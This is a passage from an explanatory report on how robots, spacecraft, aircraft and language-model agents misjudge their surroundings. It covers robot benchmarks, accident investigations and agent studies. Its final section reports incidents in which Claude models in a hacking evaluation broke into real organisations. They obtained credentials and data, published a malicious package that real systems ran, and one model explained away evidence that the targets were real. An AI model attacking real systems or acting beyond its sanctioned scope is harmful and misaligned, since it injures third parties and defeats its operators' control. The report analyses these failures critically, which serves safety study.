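| Camera position or angle | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
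| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Noise in the images | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Layout of the objects | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but some of them moved the camera to twice its usual distance or far round the scene. Even so, a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen may well see the worktop from a similar position.

The layout scores are much higher than those in *LIBERO-PRO*, partly because this category combines two kinds of change. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table barely lowered the scores of five models, but moving the target lowered scores a lot. The two studies also report different starting scores for OpenVLA (76.5% here, 93% or more in *LIBERO-PRO*), so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

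Some of the resilience to lighting comes from a second camera that many arms carry on the wrist, close to the object. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts. When both cameras were blacked out, the success rate was close to zero.

Moving a robot to a new room changes several things at once. In the table, moving the camera cuts OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 59.7%, and changing the layout cuts it to 77.1%. If the two effects were independent, making both changes would leave 59.7 × 77.1 / 97.1, or about 47%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on this model, with 2,000 trials per condition, and found that success was consistently lower than independence would predict. Tests that change one thing at a time therefore underestimate the effect of a new room.

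### The same movement whatever the instruction

Rewording the instruction did fairly little harm in both studies, but this may be because the robots made little use of it. When Zhou and colleagues replaced "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx", the arm still put the salad dressing in the basket. When they restored the instruction and put alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the arm went to pick up the soup. It made nearly the same movement even when they removed the target altogether.

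When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success hardly changed on one group of tasks but fell considerably on a second group, made up of longer tasks, so the model was using language on at least some tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the task had always been to fetch alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and models still tended to go for the soup.

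Stable scores after rewording don't show that a robot understands its instructions, because a robot that ignores them would also be unaffected by the change. The likely cause of ignoring instructions is the same as in CoinRun. If a scene always comes with the same task in training, the scene is a proxy for the instruction, and a network can score perfectly without using the words. Testing whether the flask robot follows instructions requires asking it for two different things in the same room.

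It is less clear whether these robots have learned a wrong target. Picking up soup when somebody asks for sauce looks like goal misgeneralisation, since the robot competently picks up the wrong object. But OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the object was more than a short distance from its usual place. An arm that repeats its old movement over an empty patch of table seems to have memorised a route, unlike the mouse that could reach the corner of a new maze.

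### Higher scores since then

Later models do better on the LIBERO-Plus tasks. According to *DIVA* (2026), the benchmark now has 10,030 variants, and its official rules allow a model to train only on the undisturbed tasks. The best model Fei and colleagues tested under those rules scored 69.6%. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% for π0.5, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a newer model.

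Models still often fail when the camera is moved. The model in *ΔWAM* succeeded in only 60.9% of variants with a moved camera, and the one in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) in 69.7%. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* had the highest success rate in its comparison on noisy images (88.1%), but its rate with a moved camera was 9.8%. In all three papers, the developers tested their own model.

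A high total on LIBERO-Plus also doesn't show that a robot follows instructions, because the benchmark rewords an instruction but keeps the task, so a robot that ignores the words can still succeed. *LIBERO-PRO* also changed the task, using only objects and actions from the models' training. When the task changed, π0.5 succeeded in at most 4% of attempts on the tasks in the group described above.

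More varied training helps with the kinds of variation it contains. Fei and colleagues trained one model further on more than 20,000 successful runs from altered scenes. Its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose. The training and the test used the same kinds of change, so the gains don't show that the model would cope with changes that nobody anticipated.

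### Trials in new homes

Physical Intelligence reports much better results from real rooms in *π0.5* (2025). Its robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket in three homes that were not in the training data. A single network controlled the arms and wheels, with no separate route planner. The company averaged the results of ten trials for each task and home, and reports that the robots succeeded consistently.

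The trials were scored by progress, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%. A high average therefore doesn't mean that the robot usually finished the job. The robots also had persistent trouble with features of some homes, such as unfamiliar drawer handles, and sometimes a robot's arm blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe.

To find out why the robots coped, the company also trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves. Training on the same 104 locations without the rest of the training data, which included data from other kinds of robot, gave much worse results.

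Training on data from more locations also made the robots better at picking up a named object. They improved faster with new examples of familiar kinds of object than with unfamiliar kinds. For the unfamiliar kinds, training on pictures and text from the web made a large difference.

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested a later model from the same company in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms. They gave it 14 sequences of three to six instructions each and measured the share of instructions it followed correctly, which was significantly higher than for π0.5.

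Ai and colleagues also tested whether π0.7 ignores instructions, the fault that the LIBERO studies found. In training, the robot had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When asked to do the reverse, π0.7 complied far more often than earlier models. In another test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on the opposite task. It needed help from a second network, which turned the instruction into a picture of what the scene should look like next. Such models therefore don't inevitably ignore instructions outright, but the company chose these two reversals itself.

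A person can also coach π0.7 step by step through a new task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company can then use the coaching to train the part of the system that chooses the steps, so that the robot can do the task without a coach.

Google ran similar tests. For *Gemini Robotics* (2025), its researchers changed the lighting and background, added distracting objects, and put the objects used in the task in new positions or replaced them with others of the same kind. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) adds new tasks in new environments and reports substantial gains over an earlier Google model.

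In all these trials, the company that built the robot chose the rooms and tasks and scored the results. Outsiders have tested π0.5, but on simulated tabletops, so their results don't directly confirm or contradict the trials in homes. The training also differed. A model trained in about a hundred places has less opportunity to memorise one table than a model tuned on LIBERO's fixed scenes. In *RoboColosseum*, a project led largely from universities, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim to evaluate robots at scale outside the laboratory, the kind of check that the company trials lack.

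### Asking when more than one action is plausible

Even a robot that follows instructions well needs to know what to do when an instruction fits several objects. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) proposes KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot that plans with a language model should ask for help. The model's probabilities may be badly calibrated, so a fixed rule such as "ask if the best option is below 80%" has no known error rate. KnowNo sets the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that works even if the probabilities are badly calibrated.

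Suppose designers want the right action to be among the robot's options at least 90% of the time. In its basic form, the method works like this:

1. The designers collect 19 requests typical of those the robot will receive, and record the right action for each.
2. The language model gives a probability to each of several possible actions. The designers score each request as 1 minus the probability of the right action, so a high score means that the model did badly.
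3. They sort the scores and take the 18th smallest, because 18 is 90% of 19 + 1. Say it is 0.75.
4. For a new request, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.
5. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

If the model gives four red flasks probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, the two most likely remain candidates and the robot asks which one to fetch. If the model gives one flask a probability of 0.80, the robot fetches it without asking.

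The guarantee holds because, if the new request comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18, and in those cases the robot keeps the right action.

This 90% is an average over all requests, including those where the robot asks. If the robot asks half the time and the person always answers correctly, all the errors fall in the other half, where the robot could be wrong up to 20% of the time. The guarantee also covers only the choice of action, so the robot may choose correctly and still drop the flask.

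The guarantee no longer holds in a new environment because the requests come from a different source. In the mock-up flat there may have been only one red flask, so the model usually gave the right action a high probability. In the office, it may give a probability of 0.9 to fetching a colleague's flask because it is nearer. The robot then keeps only that action and brings the wrong flask without asking anyone. If the right action's probability falls below 0.25 in 40% of office requests, the robot's options omit that action 40% of the time, regardless of what the designers calculated in the flat.

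The designers can restore the guarantee by recalibrating with requests from the office, but somebody there has to supply the right answers. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine answered requests. With fewer, the method keeps every option, so the robot asks every time.

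## Accident investigations: machines that misread their surroundings

A rocket, airliner or car that misreads its surroundings may have only seconds to correct the mistake, whereas a household robot that fetches the wrong object can usually try again. After an accident, investigators have to reconstruct what the machine sensed and did. Most of the machines in this section were following rules written by hand, in conditions their engineers had not allowed for.

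### A reused part: Ariane 5

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, lasted about 40 seconds. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) traces the loss to a navigation unit that engineers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

The unit measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Before launch, it ran an alignment routine, which found the directions of gravity and north on the assumption that the rocket was standing still. On Ariane 4, this routine continued for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. The launch team needed this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

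In flight, the routine calculated a number related to horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 4 never came near this limit in its first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. Counting from the ignition of the main engine, the failure went as follows:

- At 36.7 seconds, the number exceeded the limit in the backup unit. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any software error.
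- About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same. It sent a diagnostic pattern in place of flight data.
- The main computer treated the pattern as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
- At 39 seconds, the rocket was flying at more than 20 degrees to the airflow and began to break up.

Both units were in working order when they shut down. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which an identical backup handles well, but the backup was useless against a design error that both units shared. Lions recommends that a navigation unit never stop sending its best estimate.

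The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected only four because the computer had a workload limit and they believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and simulations of the whole flight used a software model instead of the real unit. When investigators later ran the real software with the actual trajectory, it failed in the same way.

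### A false touchdown: Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander was due to land on 3 December 1999 and study the climate near the planet's south pole. It sent no data during its descent, and nobody heard from it again. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, could therefore establish only a probable cause, which it gave in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000).

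The lander had to shut down its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row from any leg as a touchdown. It could shut down the engines in response only below 40 metres.

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could produce a false signal. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds can't cover two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always does. For lengths in between, it depends on when the signal starts, and a 16-millisecond signal covers two readings 60% of the time. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a later lander at temperatures like those on Mars. Both times, at least one leg produced a false signal longer than 20 milliseconds.

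The software stored this false touchdown. At 40 metres, it checked the current readings from each sensor and would have treated two positive ones as a fault. By then the sensor correctly showed no contact, so the sensor passed the check. But the false touchdown was still stored, so the software would have stopped the engines. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22, compared with a planned 2.4.

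The radar had just measured an altitude of 40 metres, too high for a touchdown. But the software used the altitude only to decide when to start acting on the leg sensors, and never checked their readings against it.

JPL describes how tests missed the error. When engineers simulated a sensor stuck permanently on, the software correctly ignored it, but nobody simulated a brief signal. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. An engineer discovered the error only after the loss. While testing the next lander, the engineer pressed a touchdown button too early, released it, and saw the software stop the engines prematurely. Adding one line of code to reset the stored result fixed the error.

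The investigators had little doubt that this was the cause, but they could not rule out six other plausible failures, including a landing on ground too steep or rough to survive.

### A false orientation: Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli was a European lander built to test landing on Mars. Unlike Mars Polar Lander, it transmitted data during its descent on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the findings of the European Space Agency's inquiry.

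When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its gyroscope could measure. The gyroscope output its maximum value and set a flag. While the flag was set, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum rate, though it was swinging back and forth. The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, for example, that would cause an error of about 2 degrees. The flag lasted much longer, and the error reached about 165 degrees, so the software's estimate put the lander almost upside down.

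The software calculated altitude by multiplying the radar's distance to the ground by the cosine of the angle between the radar beam and the vertical. For a lander hanging straight down, a distance of 4 kilometres gives an altitude of 4 kilometres. At an angle of 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97, so the same distance gives −3.9 kilometres.

| Seconds after parachute release | Event |
|---|---|
| 40 | The heat shield separates |
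| 56 | The radar switches on and works correctly |
| 83 | The software starts using the radar, although its readings have conflicted with the software's own estimate for more than 5 seconds |
| 86 | The lander drops its parachute |
| 88 | The thrusters start |
| 91 | The thrusters stop, about 3.7 kilometres above the ground |
| 125 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |
| 162 | Planned time of landing |

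The thrusters should have fired for about 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017), but they stopped after three. The software switched them off when a measure of energy, calculated from altitude and speed, fell below a set level, and a large negative altitude estimate put the measure far below that level.

The software had correctly detected a conflict between the radar and its own estimate. Its designers had assumed that any such conflict would come from a radar fault, and nobody planned for a wrong estimate of the lander's orientation. Since the lander couldn't land without radar, they made the software use the radar anyway after five seconds. Tolker-Nielsen points out that the software could have made two checks. An echo from the ground showed that the lander could not be upside down, and a negative altitude is impossible. The inquiry thought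 that a safe landing might still have been possible after the first error.

### A false angle: the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, it added software called MCAS. MCAS relied on one of two sensors on the nose to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the measured angle was too high, MCAS moved the tail's stabiliser for up to about nine seconds to push the nose down. It could act again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it.

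On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee concluded in its 2019 report that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

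On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees soon after take-off, while the right sensor showed about 15 degrees. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

In both cases, comparing the two sensors would have shown that one was wrong, but not which one. Boeing's revised software turns MCAS off when the sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees. This works because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. Schiaparelli could not have turned off its radar in the same way because it needed the radar to land.

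### A true reading rejected: Hakuto-R

In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its first Hakuto-R spacecraft in the Moon's Atlas crater. As the lander crossed the crater's rim, the ground below it dropped by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude rose sharply. The laser rangefinder was correct, as Mehta explains in *Moon Monday #129*. But its reading differed from the software's estimate by more than the designers had expected, so the software classified the sensor as faulty. From then on it ignored the sensor's altitude readings, according to a company statement quoted by Digital Trends.

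The lander continued its descent using its own altitude estimate. It was upright and had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as it should have done just above the surface, but ispace (2023) found that it was still about 5 kilometres up. Gizmodo reports that it then ran out of fuel and fell.

The company changed the landing site several months before launch, according to *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater*. Deccan Herald reports that the landing software was not designed for the change of altitude at the rim, and that simulations did not reveal the problem.

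The rejection rule had a sensible purpose, since a broken rangefinder could also have produced a sudden jump. As with the flask robot's rangefinder and the missing partition, the jump alone could not show whether the sensor or the expectation was wrong. A map of the new route could have settled this, because it would have shown the drop at the rim.

### An object that fitted no category: Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crossing, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2019 report that the system's design did not account for pedestrians who crossed elsewhere. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

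| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
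| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her as a new, stationary object even though she was walking steadily across the road. When it labeled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to predict movement, it predicted that she would follow the lane. If it had kept her earlier positions when the label changed, it would have had several seconds of evidence that she was crossing.

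The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but it delayed braking for one second to check the hazard, because its developers were concerned about false alarms. It began to slow the car only 0.2 seconds before impact. At 44 miles per hour, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. The prediction came slightly too late for the car to stop, but immediate braking at that rate could have cut the impact speed from about 39 miles per hour to about 17.

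### Moon landings in 2025

Three commercial spacecraft tried to land on the Moon in 2025. Firefly's Blue Ghost landed upright on 2 March after moving twice to avoid hazards. Four days later, Intuitive Machines' Athena came to rest on its side in a crater near the south pole. The company blamed noisy laser altimeter readings, long shadows, and craters that looked different from those in its orbital images.

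On 5 June, ispace lost its second lander, Resilience. Its rangefinder produced valid readings too late for the lander to slow down, and the company later pointed to a fault in the rangefinder itself. Always favouring the altimeter might have saved ispace's first lander, but it would not have helped Resilience.

### Robotaxis that stop and ask

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived together that staff fell behind, and some cars stood still in already congested traffic. The company suspended its service.

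Suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars normally send 10, so each car gets an answer almost at once. If a power cut raises that to 100, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and a car that asks after ten minutes has 600 requests ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. Each car is following a cautious rule, but the rule works only if few cars need help at the same time. The method that lets household robots ask about ambiguous requests also depends on somebody being free to answer.

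In 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Some stopped first, then drove on while the bus's warning signals were still active. Waymo recalled its software in December, but Austin's school district reported further cases after an update, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

### Why no fixed threshold would have worked

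Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R both had a correct altimeter and a wrong internal estimate. When the two conflicted, Schiaparelli's software began using the altimeter readings after five seconds, while Hakuto-R's software rejected them for the rest of the flight. Schiaparelli's rule might have saved Hakuto-R. Hakuto-R's rule would not have saved Schiaparelli, because Schiaparelli could not land without its radar altimeter.

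A wider limit would have let Hakuto-R accept the 3-kilometre jump at the crater rim. But a limit that wide would also accept a 2-kilometre error from a failing altimeter, which would wreck a lander close to the ground. On the two 737s, a faulty sensor caused a difference of 21 degrees or more, and the software should have rejected its reading.

A duration threshold has similar limits. If Mars Polar Lander had required five positive readings instead of two, it would have ignored a false signal of 33 milliseconds. But a real touchdown would then have taken 40 to 50 milliseconds to register, leaving almost no time to stop the engines. Resetting the stored result removed the error without this delay.

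The better checks used other evidence about what caused an unexpected reading, such as a map of the crater, the fact that a lander can't be below ground, or a second measurement with different weaknesses. Designers can tighten or relax a threshold based on this evidence, but only if they have thought of the possible causes.

### Backups, people and safe stops

The machines differed in what they could have fallen back on:

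| Machine | Evidence that could have exposed the error | Person able to intervene | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | None from the identical backup | None | Keep sending the best estimate |
| Mars Polar Lander | Radar altitude | None | Keep the engines on until a new contact signal |
| Schiaparelli | Radar echoes, accelerometers, elapsed time | None | A simpler landing mode using the radar |
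| Boeing 737 MAX | The second angle sensor | Two pilots | Turn MCAS off |
| Hakuto-R | A map of the route | Controllers on Earth, with little time | Let the rangefinder back in |
| Uber test car | The pedestrian's earlier positions | One operator | Brake |

Only the car could have stopped and waited. A spacecraft descending on its engines uses fuel every second, so a pause can destroy it. Hakuto-R crashed because its slow descent used up its fuel. A safe fallback for such machines has to give them another way to continue.

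A person can help only if they have enough time and a clear idea of what is wrong. The evening before the Lion Air accident, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric stabiliser motor, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched the motor off, but they were flying so fast that the force of the air made the hand wheel very hard to turn. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

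In Tempe, the operator had been looking at a phone and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety procedures. Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

### What accident reports leave out

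Investigators rarely study the occasions when a doubtful design does no harm. Ariane 4 flew with the same navigation software as Ariane 5 without this failure. The Lion Air crew's recovery became widely known only because the next flight crashed. Tolker-Nielsen believes that Schiaparelli would probably have landed if the gyroscope's flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, and that nobody would have found the other weaknesses. There is no comparable record of the false readings that similar checks have blocked, so these accidents can't show whether rejecting surprising data does more harm than good.

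Investigators also reconstructed the causes from evidence of varying quality. Schiaparelli's transmissions and Ariane 5's recovered computers allow a detailed account, whereas the explanation for Mars Polar Lander's loss rests on tests done afterwards. Even with a flight recorder, investigators may disagree about part of the cause. Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor failure on Flight 302 to an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. The main accounts of the commercial Moon landers and the power cut come from the companies themselves.

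Most of these machines used fixed rules and did not learn. Uber's car and the robotaxis used trained networks to recognise objects, but there is no sign in the published accounts that they changed their policies during the trip. There was also little doubt about any machine's target. Schiaparelli is a poor example of goal misgeneralisation because its software had the wrong altitude rather than the wrong goal. It carried out the last steps of a landing in the right order, but nearly 4 kilometres above the ground.

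## Tests and incidents: language-model agents on computers and networks

Unlike the Mars landers, language-model agents that work on a computer can usually stop, look around or ask somebody before they act. Researchers have run controlled tests of how well agents use these opportunities. In 2026, agents taking hacking tests also attacked real organisations. The reports on those incidents describe agents that misjudged their environment or what their operators wanted.

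### Guessing at incomplete requests

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents notice that a request lacks important details in *Ambig-SWE*. They took 500 real bug reports, all of which human reviewers had judged complete enough to act on. The language model GPT-4o shortened each report, leaving out details such as code samples and error messages. The agent had to fix the software and could question another copy of GPT-4o, which played the user and answered only from the full report.

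The agents almost never asked questions when their instructions didn't mention asking. In another test, each agent received either a complete or a shortened report. A neutral prompt told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong prompt told it that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often the agents asked.

| Model | Neutral prompt, shortened reports | Neutral prompt, complete reports | Strong prompt, shortened reports | Strong prompt, complete reports |
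|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strong prompt gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 fewer misses and more false alarms, as a lower criterion would in signal detection theory. Llama asked about nearly everything, so its questions gave almost no indication of which reports were incomplete. Only Claude Sonnet 4 had fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

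When the researchers required the models to ask questions, Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports, and Llama reached 54% of its own. Sonnet 4 read the code first and then asked roughly four questions whose answers were not in the code. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions on average. It sometimes searched for the file it needed to change again, even after the user had told it which one it was.

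These models date from 2024 and 2025. The test is harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because real users who write vague reports tend to leave in more code and error messages than GPT-4o did. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that some models had already seen the repairs in training, which would make guessing look more successful than it is.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 100 programming jobs adapted from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Each original client had paid at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client, with no set limit, then wrote the software without further help. It passed only if the software met every requirement tested. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a pass rate of 67%.

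For two models, the researchers also varied how much the agent could find out:

| Model | No questions allowed | After questioning the client | All requirements given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The first column probably exaggerates the harm from guessing. The tests run every program in a fixed way, so an agent that guesses the wrong input format can fail even if its software is otherwise sensible. The gap between the last two columns is more informative, because it remains after the agent has asked everything it wanted to. Part of the gap comes from questions the agent never thought to ask, and part comes from misunderstanding. Depending on the model, agents gave wrong answers on 3 to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

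Li and colleagues instructed the agents to ask questions, so their results don't show whether current models would do so unprompted. Their simulated client also always had a clear goal. *RealSWE* (2026) notes that users may leave out the intended behaviour because it is unclear to them too. Asking these users can't reveal a target they haven't chosen, although it may prompt them to choose one. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore examines which questions users can answer and which kinds of information most affect success, and uses the results to train models to ask better questions.

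### Exploring too little

An agent can also have a clear request but know too little about its surroundings. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured this with a method called Task2Quiz. The agent plays text games set in buildings with locked doors, containers and keys. Its tasks are meant to take it past as many rooms and objects as possible. It then answers questions about the building, such as where an object is, which rooms connect and which key fits a lock. The full set has 30 buildings, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions.

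GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, completed 34% of the tasks but answered 59% of the questions correctly. Agents usually completed fewer tasks with added memory software than with the whole record of play, perhaps because the software's summaries left out details.

The agents did badly on properties they could discover only by acting, such as whether a box is locked. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 36% of questions about these properties, compared with 63% of questions about the location of objects. Liu and colleagues conclude that too little exploration is the main obstacle.

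The scoring makes that conclusion less certain. An agent that never tried the box gets full credit for saying it can't know. Agents lose credit for forgetting or misreading what they saw, or for claiming to know something they never checked. An agent that explored little could therefore score well by admitting it, which may partly explain why Qwen3-32B beat GPT-5.1 in the quiz.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured exploration more directly. They listed checkpoints for each of their simulated environments, including places, important objects and facts about what the objects do. An agent then had up to 100 steps to explore without a task. It summarised what it had learned, and a second agent used the summary to attempt a task. The second agent was always the small model Qwen3-4B, so any difference in its success came from the summary.

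| Exploring agent | Checkpoints found | Change in the second agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |

Without notes, the second agent succeeded in about 23% of tasks. Opus 4.5's notes raised that rate by more than a third, while notes from the weak explorers lowered it slightly. The harm didn't follow coverage exactly, since notes from the explorer that found the least did less damage than notes from two that found more. But even agents that Ye and colleagues had trained to explore produced harmful notes when they had only ten steps, so a few scattered observations can evidently mislead a reader enough to be worse than none.

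The last row shows that training for task success made Qwen3-4B explore less. This training rewards an agent for finishing, and in a familiar environment the quickest way to finish is to skip exploring. Ye and colleagues then trained a version that was also rewarded for finding checkpoints, in one practice run for every five on tasks. It succeeded in 77.2% of tasks, compared with 73.9% for the version trained on tasks alone. Exploring first raised its success rate to 79.5% but did not help the version trained on tasks alone.

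The two kinds of training also produced different failures. In failed runs, agents trained only on tasks repeated earlier actions 63% of the time and never recovered from an error. Agents with exploration training repeated earlier actions 25% of the time and recovered from errors 20% of the time.

Exploration was harmless in these simulations, and the 100 steps did not count against the agent. On a live network, an agent that tests every system to see whether it can get in may do damage or break the law.

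### Distracting and false information

Both studies also included distractors. The buildings in Task2Quiz contain keys that are useless for any task, and the best model matched keys to locks correctly in only 49% of questions. Ye and colleagues moved objects in their household simulation, changed what actions require and added distractors. Success fell substantially for the agent trained only on tasks, and least for the agent that had learned to explore and did so before attempting the task.

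False information is harder for an agent to handle than useless keys, which only distract it. An agent that checks a false claim against other sources may find it repeated there, as with the rumour on the shared feed described earlier. The agent may also have good reason to trust the source. Most agents should believe what their operators tell them about the environment, but in the first of the 2026 incidents the operators were wrong.

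### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its Claude models had to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", by breaking into a fictional company's machines. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that supplied the tests. In six runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

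Three models were involved, and each interpreted the signs differently.

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In all four of its runs, it eventually wrote that the system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It continued the attack in all four and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of company data.
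- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, it had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation after all, because it did not recognise the authorities that certified its connections and because the date was in 2026. When automated scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted parts of the test.
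- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Like the Hakuto-R lander, Mythos 5 rejected accurate information because it differed from what it expected. The date and the certificates were genuine, but the model took the mismatch as a sign that somebody had staged them. The error was partly excusable, since designers of such tests do include realistic details, which made a convincing website weak evidence either way. The effort needed to publish the package was stronger evidence that the environment was real. Mythos 5 had to sign up for outside services and tried to obtain money, and Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer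 just a test.

A mistaken belief doesn't fully justify the attack either. Suppose that capturing the flag earns 10 points and attacking a real company loses 1,000. An agent that is 95% sure it is in a simulation should expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5 points from attacking. It should attack only if the chance that the company is real is below about 1%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning kept the agent in the tiger problem from opening a door that was probably safe. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

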